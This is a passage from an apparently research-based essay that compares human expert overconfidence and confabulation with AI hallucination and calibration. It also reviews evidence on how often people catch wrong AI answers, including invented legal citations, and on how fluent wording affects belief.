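A fluent speaker who knows nothing about a subject can fool professionals. For *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Donald Naftulin and colleagues hired an actor to lecture on mathematical game theory in medical education. They coached him to fill the talk with contradictions, invented words and irrelevant remarks, and to deliver it with warmth and humor. The 55 people who saw him, live or on tape, included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, and they gave mostly favorable ratings.

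The experiment had no genuine lecture for comparison, and the audience weren't experts in game theory. It still shows that a person can have an expert's style without the knowledge, which Magnus treats as the distinctive problem with chatbots. But producing one such lecture took a trained actor and some coaching, whereas anyone can get an equally polished text from a model in seconds.

Dr Fox knew that he was pretending, but Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) looked for people who claim too much knowledge without realising it. They asked 100 people to rate their knowledge of personal finance in general and of 15 financial terms, three of which the researchers had invented, such as "annualized credit". People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms than others did. Their expertise was self-rated, and they only had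 to rate their familiarity with each term, whereas a model asked about the same terms might write a paragraph explaining each one.

Doctors provide a closer comparison. Ashley Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave 118 general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10, which would have given a colleague little indication that nearly all the harder diagnoses were wrong.

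*Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* found a similar pattern across seven cases. Accuracy fell from 70% on the easiest case to 35% on the hardest, while average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.3 out of 10. In *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*, physiotherapists rated their confidence at about 62 out of 100 on both a medium and a difficult case. No more than 44% of them chose the same diagnosis on the first case, and no more than 42% did on the second, so most of them must have been wrong on each.

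Doctors' confidence can be some guide to their accuracy. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* reports that confidence was strongly associated with accuracy when clinicians assessed images of marks on the face that might be melanoma. On the hardest version of the task, clinicians were right 52.8% of the time when mildly or very confident, compared with 48.7% overall. On the easiest version, the figures were 78.1% and 71.2%. Checking the less confident diagnoses first would help a reviewer somewhat, but many of the confident diagnoses would also be wrong.

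Doctors may also notice that a case is difficult without acting on it. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, medical residents found cases more complex, and put more effort into them, when they got the diagnosis wrong. But they wanted to consult extra resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A supervisor who waited for residents to ask for help would therefore have learned little about which diagnoses to check.

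### How often it happens and on what subjects

No study described here measures how often healthy experts give fluent false accounts within their own fields, so their rate can't be compared with a model's hallucination rate. The difference between people and models is one of degree, and on shared tests of knowledge, good models now often make fewer errors than the people they are compared with. A model's hallucination rate also depends heavily on the subject. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites evidence that only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were invented when the questions concerned science with a broad, established consensus.

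Models and people also differ in the range of subjects they will write about, and this difference, though still one of degree, is larger. A cardiologist who confidently misreads a scan will probably decline to draft a contract under Latvian law. A model may write both the scan report and the contract in the same professional style. An employer can guess the limits of a person's knowledge from her training, but has no such guide to the limits of a model's.

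Human overclaiming may cover fewer subjects than a model's, but it occurs where other people are most inclined to believe it. Participants in Atir and colleagues' study claimed the most knowledge of invented terms in the subject they thought they knew best, and people rely on experts mainly within the experts' own fields.

### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), Steyvers and the neuroscientist Megan Peters review research on how well people and models judge their own answers. They conclude that, given the same task, both tend to be overconfident, and that their confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well. They base this on experiments by Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, published as *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025).

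People and models may arrive at confidence in a similar way. According to one theory of human judgment, a person feels sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree, which is much like checking whether a model's repeated answers agree. Steyvers and Peters also note that training improves confidence judgments in both people and models, so neither has a fixed level of overconfidence.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on several sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known of the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise without vanity or wishful thinking, because confidence that is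 only a noisy guide to accuracy won't fall far enough when questions get harder or rise far enough when they get easier.

Michael and colleagues wanted to vary difficulty precisely, so they asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probability from US government life tables. When the guess had to be within a year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%.

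The results allow a rough comparison with doctors if one point on the clinicians' ten-point scales is treated as 10 percentage points, as in the table. For the six ordinary chat models, each 10-point increase in difficulty raised overconfidence by about 7.3 points, so confidence fell by only about 2.7 points. For the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, overconfidence rose by 1.7 points and confidence fell by about 8.3.

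| Group | Fall in confidence for each 10-point fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Internists | 1.6 points |
| Dentists and dental students | 2.5 points |
| Chat models | About 2.7 points |
| Reasoning models | About 8.3 points |

On this measure the clinicians resemble the chat models, and the reasoning models do much better. But it was obvious which life-expectancy questions were harder, since anyone can see that guessing within 1 year is harder than guessing within 20, while the difficulty of a misleading medical case isn't obvious. The clinicians' ratings also weren't probabilities, and their figures come from a handful of cases. So the table doesn't show that reasoning models would judge their own diagnoses better than doctors judge theirs.

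Other direct comparisons favor people. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, held live quiz contests in which the clues to each answer gradually became easier. Players had to judge when to risk an answer. The people were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models with one human volunteer on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some asked for a particular word in a famous book, and others were nearly impossible to know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The volunteer could use the internet but had only one minute per question.

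The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total before averaging if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would average 0.1875. The volunteer scored 0.105, and the two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875.

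The volunteer and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had nearly the same Brier score, but that score rewards accuracy as well as good judgment of one's own answers. The volunteer got 70.5% right. Stating 70.5% confidence every time would have given a score of 0.705 × 0.295, or about 0.208, and varying the confidence from question to question cut that by half. Gemini got 82.7% right, which gives a constant-confidence score of 0.143, and its actual score was only 28% lower. The volunteer's confidence was therefore more informative relative to this baseline. This comparison is a useful way to assess people and models, but one volunteer is weak evidence about people in general.

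Models differ greatly in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. On a Chinese nursing exam, *Performance of the Large Language Models* found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave high confidence to 99% of its right answers and 94% of its wrong ones. High confidence therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.53. In a test of newer models, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated in the simpler condition, but was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

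Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help. It did in the life-expectancy test, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better calibrated at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. But when models forecast real events in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting had the highest calibration error (0.395) and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest (0.120), although the two were about equally accurate.

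Moran (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities. If it does, a model that is confident it can answer a question should do better on that question than a model that isn't. Across 20 leading models and six benchmarks, such differences in confidence predicted performance only slightly, and not at all after Moran adjusted for some models being more confident in general. The models' confidence may therefore have reflected how hard a question usually is, which an outsider could also judge, rather than their own ability to answer it.

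People and models might differ in kind if people have knowledge of their own minds that models lack. But Moran didn't test people, and Steyvers and Peters cite research suggesting that models predict their own behavior better than another model can. Reviewers can use a general estimate of difficulty to decide what to check, regardless of where the estimate comes from. For them, people and models differ by degree in how closely their confidence follows accuracy, and models differ from each other as much as they differ from people.

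### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Even if people and models behave alike, the same word may not suit both. Some researchers reject "hallucination" for AI errors because a model perceives nothing. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* uses "confabulation" partly for this reason and partly to avoid stigmatising people who hallucinate. De Boer and colleagues think "hallucination" fits speech-to-text software that inserts words nobody spoke, because such software processes an incoming signal. They use "confabulation" for language models, except when a model repeats a mistake from its training data, in which case they call it misinformed.

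The philosopher Michael Townsen Hicks and two colleagues argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who wants to hide the truth. Hicks and colleagues distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which lacks that intention. They think ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, since it generates statements that look like claims to truth without any concern for whether they are true.

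One of the three, Joe Slater, also co-wrote *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* (Scientific American, 2024), which argues that the choice of word affects whom people blame. "Hallucination" can make an error sound like something unfortunate that happened to the machine. But the term "bullshit" doesn't help people find errors, because on this account a model is indifferent to the truth even when its answer is correct.

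Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words. They argue that a metaphor must draw on something people understand, the two things compared must be similar enough, and there must be a workable way to match their parts. "Hallucination" meets none of these conditions because researchers disagree about what hallucinations are, chatbots have no conscious perceptions, and writing a sentence is more like an action than like seeing or hearing.

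Pantsar and Fabry object to "confabulation" first because the word has many meanings. Narrowing it to false memories doesn't help, they argue, because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. People also confabulate to make sense of themselves and their experiences, and nothing suggests that chatbots do. They also object to "bullshit", arguing that even the soft kind presupposes a speaker with an agenda. The hard kind requires an intention to mislead, and they don't accept that a chatbot has intentions just because people can describe it as if it did. They prefer plain words such as "inaccurate" or "wrong". The abstract of their later version in the journal Synthese names only hallucinating and bullshitting as the most popular metaphors.

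These objections weaken the inference from the shared word "confabulation" that models and patients go wrong for the same reasons. They do less to weaken a comparison of behavior, which is all that de Boer and colleagues defend. Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes judging whether a model produces bullshit by the quality of its output. Reviewers have to judge in much the same way, since they usually have only the output to examine.

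The differences in mechanism matter for prevention. A doctor who sees confabulation as a memory failure will try to help the patient's memory. AI developers can add a search tool or change how they grade a model's guesses.

### Who answers for a wrong statement

Pantsar and Fabry's point about agency has practical consequences after someone finds an error. A person who asserts something commits to it, and the listener can demand reasons or complain if the claim is false. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that a chatbot's sentences look like assertions but lack this commitment. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that a chatbot will readily produce an apology for a mistake but may not be the kind of thing that can take responsibility or repair trust.

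A model can't bear the consequences of its errors as a person can. This is a difference of kind, but institutions can partly make up for it by holding the company or professional who uses the model responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misled a customer about discounted fares for bereaved travelers. In the insurance case before Judge Wilner, the lawyers had to explain the false citations.

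The difference between people and AI is more one of degree when a reviewer questions the source of an answer. A reviewer can ask a radiologist what she saw on the scan, or ask a model why it gave an answer. The model's reply may be false, as when ChatGPT assured a lawyer that it had found his cases in legal databases. But the stocking and photograph experiments showed that people's sincere, detailed explanations can also have nothing to do with the real cause. Patients who confabulate may hold to a story when challenged, whereas chatbots often apologise and change the answer, but neither reaction shows which answer was right.

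The forum post *A quick remark on so-called hallucinations in LLMs* suggests that people naturally make things up and stay close to the facts partly because they have to deal with others. If so, some human reliability comes from social contact and its consequences rather than better self-knowledge. A surgeon, for example, builds her reputation slowly, works with colleagues who remember her mistakes, and has a career to lose.

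A model can acquire a track record much faster than a person can, because testers can put thousands of questions to it in a day. But the record may soon be out of date. Claude Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate nine points higher than Fable 5's, so experience with the older model was an imperfect guide to its successor. Models and people differ in degree in how much others can learn from their track records, but they differ in kind in what they stand to lose, since a bad reputation costs the developer money while the model itself loses nothing.

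### What the human record does to the four views

Fluent confabulation isn't distinctive to AI, which most supports the view that people and AI share the failing. Internists were nearly as confident on cases they almost always got wrong as on much easier ones, and people were as certain as usual when defending choices they had never made. But most of the medical studies measured confidence with private ratings. A doctor who feels 64% sure may write "possible" in her notes or state the diagnosis without qualification. Those ratings don't show which she does, so they don't prove that experts' written errors are as hard to spot as a model's.

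The missing-cue view is stronger as a claim about the setting than as a claim about confidence. An expert's field limits what she will write about, and she has a reputation to protect, so knowing who wrote an answer helps a reviewer judge its reliability. The wide differences between models are encouraging for the recoverable-doubt view, because they suggest that poor calibration isn't built into the technology. Supporters of the checking view can point out that neither a doctor's confidence nor her explanation would have been a safe substitute for a test result.

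A direct test would give specialists and current models the same difficult cases from the specialists' field, all with known outcomes and a few containing invented drugs or diseases. Each would write an ordinary report and separately state a probability that the diagnosis was right. Researchers could then count how often each described an invented drug as real, and calculate one AUROC for how well the wording of the reports separated right diagnoses from wrong ones and another for the stated probabilities. If specialists and models scored about the same on the wording, the view that they share this failing would be right about the documents that reviewers read.

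## How often people notice wrong AI answers

A confident wrong answer does little harm if readers spot the mistake. How often they do is hard to measure, because researchers can see what people do with an answer but not what they suspect about it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong) from verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A busy person may doubt an answer and still use it without checking. Nearly all of the 18 studies in the review measured reliance, but only two looked at skepticism. Most research therefore counts the wrong answers that people rely on, which may include some that they doubted.

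### Judging an answer from its explanation

Steyvers and colleagues measured suspicion more directly. They showed people a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, each saw 40 questions. Some judged answers to multiple-choice exam questions from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2, and others judged trivia answers from a small version of GPT-4o. These older models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, partly because the researchers chose many on which the models' internal confidence was low. Someone reading a current model's answers would see far fewer errors.

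The models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. So the probabilities contained information about errors that readers couldn't get from the text.

Participants who thought they knew a subject did not do clearly better. With GPT-3.5, those who expected to score above 50% on a topic had an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But these were members of the public rating themselves, so the result is weak evidence about real experts.

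In a second experiment, the researchers showed 179 of the participants answers with a long explanation, a short one or none, in wording that was sure, somewhat sure or unsure. People believed the sure versions more than the unsure ones, and longer explanations more than shorter ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, but the extra words didn't help people find errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

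Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings in which an unsure explanation happened to go with low internal confidence, a somewhat sure one with medium confidence, and a sure one with high confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than those of people who had read ordinary explanations.

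However, participants' own answers didn't improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they picked an answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they picked the same one. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. With matched wording, people could tell which answers to doubt, but they didn't know enough to correct them. A lawyer or doctor who could look up the answer would benefit more from the same warning.

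### Giving up "I don't know"

Steyvers and colleagues told participants to judge every answer. In ordinary life, people can also decline to answer, which protects them from error when they know that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still decline when a chatbot is available.

In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Little online text mentions such details, and the model used in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. A hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

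In experiments 1a and 1b, half of the participants could ask the AI for advice on each question. Experiments 2 to 4 also varied whether people earned money for accuracy. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically, much like AI summaries above search results.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
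| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The drop in right answers is more worrying than the drop in "I don't know". If people had turned to the AI only when they had no idea, they would have kept the right answers they could give unaided, and the share of right answers would have stayed near 28%. In the unpaid part of experiment 2 it was 10%, so many people must have given up a right answer, or one they could have worked out, for a wrong suggestion. Average confidence was also much higher with AI, at 76 out of 100 compared with 30 without it.

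Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid off only if they had more than a 50% chance of being right. In experiment 2, people without AI answered 33% of questions correctly and 46% incorrectly under this rule, which works out to a loss of about 8 cents over six questions. People with AI got 17% right and 81% wrong, a loss of about 38 cents.

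Payment made people more careful. In experiment 2, people who could ask for advice asked for it on 4.9 of the six questions when they were paid, compared with 5.4 when they weren't, and they got more answers right when paid. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would encourage "I don't know" less when AI was available, but they found no evidence of this. In experiment 3, which reminded people of the payment with every question, payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it. Neither increase was nearly large enough to offset the effect of the AI.

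Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following this advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That seems too harsh, because the participants had little reason to suspect that somebody had picked the questions to make the AI fail. For a person used to chatbots that are right nine times in ten, it would be sensible to follow one on a question about an obscure film. The experiments show that nothing in the wrong answers put most readers off, but Marcoccia and colleagues say that they haven't tested how often people would accept errors from a system that is usually right. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often answered the same questions correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest.

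The stakes were also tiny. Someone who skims a film quiz for a few cents may read a contract more carefully.

### Advice that simple arithmetic can refute

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used problems whose wrong answers people could catch by thinking, unlike a question about the color of the uniforms in a film. The problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

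Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation. The first experiment was held in a laboratory with 359 people. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

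People working alone got 46% of the problems right. With the chatbot available, they got 71% right when its advice was correct and 32% when it was wrong. Having the chatbot also raised their average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its advice was wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using it to help one think. Their figures suggest a milder reading for many participants. For every 100 questions where wrong advice was available, people consulted the chatbot about 53 times and followed it about 42 times, but they got only about 14 fewer questions right than people working alone. So in roughly two thirds of the cases where people followed wrong advice, they would probably have been wrong anyway, often with the same tempting answer, while in the other third the chatbot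 misled them.

Participants noticed some of the errors, since they rejected 20% of the wrong advice and only 7% of the right advice. As a yes-or-no signal of error, rejection has an AUROC of (1 + 0.202 − 0.073) / 2, or about 0.56, which is close to what Steyvers and colleagues found with a different task and different models.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on questions with wrong advice fell from 20% to 12%. The third experiment was designed to make people more careful. Half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed right advice slightly more often. Their AUROC by the same calculation was about 0.67, compared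 with 0.54 for the others.

Participants received the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which one helped. The feedback may have mattered more, because people who repeatedly learn that the chatbot was wrong have a good reason to work out the next problem themselves. Even with both, participants followed wrong advice more than half the time.

Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice. In the first experiment, people who did well on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong advice, and people who enjoy effortful thinking gave more right answers when the advice was wrong. On problems like these, readers who can solve the problem themselves can catch a wrong answer even when nothing in the text warns them.

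### Doctors reviewing drafts

Doctors ought to do better than quiz volunteers, since they know the subject and their patients depend on them. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors.

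According to epocrates, a medical reference service, only 5 to 7 of the 20 doctors (25% to 35%) dealt adequately with each error. The earlier calculation for a reviewer with time for 20 checks assumed that a check always finds the error if there is one. These doctors saw every draft and still let most of the errors through, so a reviewer who only reads the selected answers could do much worse than that calculation suggests.

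The study is small, and four errors can't represent everything that goes wrong in a reply to a patient. The doctors also knew the patients only from written information. A doctor who has treated someone for ten years might notice at once that a draft mentions the wrong drug. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error, and doctors may be less alert to errors if they are rarer in practice.

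*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals in a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The professionals used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. An error in an unused draft can't reach a patient, so the simulation may exaggerate the danger in real inboxes. But the low rate doesn't show that staff noticed errors, because the system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

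### People who already know what the answer should say

Doctors who use AI to take notes are better placed to notice errors, because they can compare the note with what they remember the patient saying. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners that included 141 current users of such tools, 44% of users said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documents. 41% said they corrected nearly all of them, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Half of the users considered the errors minor or insignificant. Errors were more likely when several people were in the room or the patient had a complicated history.

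This survey is the best evidence here that knowledgeable users catch AI errors in their daily work, but the doctors could report only the errors they had found. If a tool makes errors in 30% of its notes and a doctor finds errors in only 20% of them, the missed errors don't appear in the survey results and the doctor seems careful.

Programmers have an advantage too, because they can run code or trace what it does. Stenberg's team at curl, for example, found the false alarms in an AI-assisted list of "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026), 63 senior computer engineering students described how they recognise hallucinations. Nearly half of their comments mentioned a check, such as running the code, looking at the professor's slides or asking the model again to see whether the answer changed.

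The other comments described signs in the answer itself. Students became suspicious when an answer was illogical or inconsistent, gave no sources, or was too general. Some also distrusted long explanations of simple things and "big words", although longer explanations made Steyvers and colleagues' participants more confident. Several said that a model's confident tone could mislead users. The students' accounts show that some AI errors have visible signs, but not how many lack them, because students couldn't report errors they didn't notice.

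Expertise may also help less as the material gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators assessed answers from several models over three rounds of tasks. They were looking for faults, which most readers aren't, but they relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible.

### What users remember

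Surveys of ordinary users also miss the errors that users don't notice. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, questioned 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used such tools, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't and 14% weren't sure. One of the unsure wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." The 18% who said they hadn't may also have come across hallucinations without noticing.

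More than half of those who had noticed hallucinations said they recognized them by the poor content. Only 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. About half of the users said that hallucinations hadn't changed their trust in the system, and 31% reported a significant loss of trust. At least two of these seem to have lost trust during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example.

Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. More than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much, so they had found out about at least some of their mistakes.

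### Invented citations in court

Law has the most extensive public record of AI errors that people failed to notice in time. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, usually citations of nonexistent cases. The database held about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 when Robert (2026) interviewed Charlotin in November for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

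The total number of cases has more than tripled in a year, but the number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 new cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits better AI tools for most of the decline. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the database grew by about 1,620 over the same period, so more than 200 of the additions seem to be older cases that came to light late. The recent quarters may grow in the same way, which would make the decline smaller than it looks.

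An invented case is among the easiest AI errors to expose, since a search of a legal database shows whether it exists. Invented citations still get past people whose job is to check them. In Britain, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. The case came from an AI response to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in The Cedar Lounge Revolution's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. Charlotin also lists a Georgia case in which both the prosecutor and the judge had used invented material, and the trial court's order was thrown out.

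The count doesn't measure how often lawyers notice errors. Many entries involve people who represented themselves and may not have known how to check a citation. The database also includes only errors that a court discussed, so it misses false citations that nobody looked up. The total would fall if AI invented fewer cases, if lawyers caught more of them before filing, or if judges and opponents stopped finding them. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, which further complicates its total.

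Charlotin says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research tools. If lawyers filed the output of such tools without reading it, there would probably be far more than 2,334 cases. Lawyers probably discard or correct most of the errors before they reach a judge. Some must have reached a judge and gone unnoticed, particularly citations to real cases that didn't support the argument, which are harder to catch than citations to cases that don't exist.

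### Whether AI makes errors harder to notice

People accept most wrong AI answers when they can't easily check them, and many when they can. But these experiments don't show that AI errors are harder to notice than human ones, because none of them gave a second group of reviewers the same errors in a human expert's words. The twenty doctors, for example, might also have missed most of the errors in a colleague's drafts.

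In the nearest available comparison, listeners who judged eyewitnesses by voice scored an AUROC of about 0.55, while readers of AI explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. The tasks are too different for the gap to mean much, but the figures don't support the idea that people are good at sensing human errors and unable to sense a model's, which favors the shared-failing view. The rise in confidence may still support the missing-cue view, because people who feel sure have little reason to check again. In both sets of experiments on AI advice, people became much surer of themselves when half or more of the advice was wrong.

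The difference between the models' AUROC of about 0.75 and their readers' 0.6 supports the recoverable-doubt view, though only for older models. The checking view has more support, because the people who did best either could compare the answer with something else, such as a consultation they remembered or a program they could run, or learned straight away when they had been wrong.

Researchers could adapt Biro and colleagues' simulation to make the missing comparison between drafts written by people and by AI. Doctors would review replies to the same patients, half written by colleagues and half by a current model, with the same mistakes in both. Each draft would be randomly labeled as a colleague's or an AI's. If doctors caught fewer mistakes in the model's drafts whichever label they carried, the model's writing would be making mistakes harder to notice. If only the label affected how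 many mistakes doctors caught, the cause would be how much they trust the source, and restoring hesitation to the text wouldn't fix the problem.

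## Whether fluent wording makes people believe wrong answers

People accepted most of the wrong AI answers that they couldn't easily check, but this doesn't show that polished wording persuaded them. Someone who believed a chatbot about the color of a film team's uniform might also have believed a reply of one misspelled word. To find out whether style matters, researchers have to keep an answer's content the same and change only the wording.

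Style could do harm by making readers believe all answers more, or by making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A general rise in belief is often harmless. Suppose a system is right 91% of the time, and better wording leads readers to accept 10 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong answers. Out of 100 answers, they would accept about nine more right ones and one more wrong one. Getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones is more harmful because readers don't gain any right answers to make up for it.

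### Statements in easy and hard colors

Research on the fluency heuristic grew out of work on repetition. People rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. One explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to understand, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. *Illusory implications* describes Daniel Gilbert's rival explanation, that people at first believe any idea they consider and have to "unbelieve" it afterwards. To test the first explanation, researchers needed to make a statement easier to read without repeating it.

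In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Half were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones more often. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, ease of reading increased belief in both true and false statements.

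The effect of color in Reber and Schwarz's study was small, with a d of 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues found a d of 0.49 for repetition. If ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen easy-to-read statement gets a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen hard-to-read one with probability Φ(0.13/√2), or about 54%, where 50% would mean no effect. The same calculation gives about 64% for repeated statements compared with new ones.

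In a 2009 review, Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer argued that ease affects judgment in similar ways whatever produces it. If so, a well-organized paragraph could affect judgment as an easy-to-read text color does. But *Fluency, prediction and motivation* distinguishes perceptual fluency, the ease of recognising something, from conceptual fluency, the ease of working with its meaning. Color changes perceptual fluency, while a chatbot's clear explanation mainly changes conceptual fluency, so the color experiments are only indirect evidence about AI prose.

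Decision researchers also use "fluency heuristic" to mean judging by speed of recall. For example, someone who recognises two city names may guess that the one that came to mind faster is the larger city. This heuristic depends on memory, not on how a text reads.

The effect of fluent wording may also depend on what else a person has been reading. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes a hypothesis that a statement seems truer when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several difficult ones. If this is right, polish should have the most effect on readers who are used to clumsy text, as Stenberg was when curl received its first well-written false report, and little effect on people who read polished AI answers all day.

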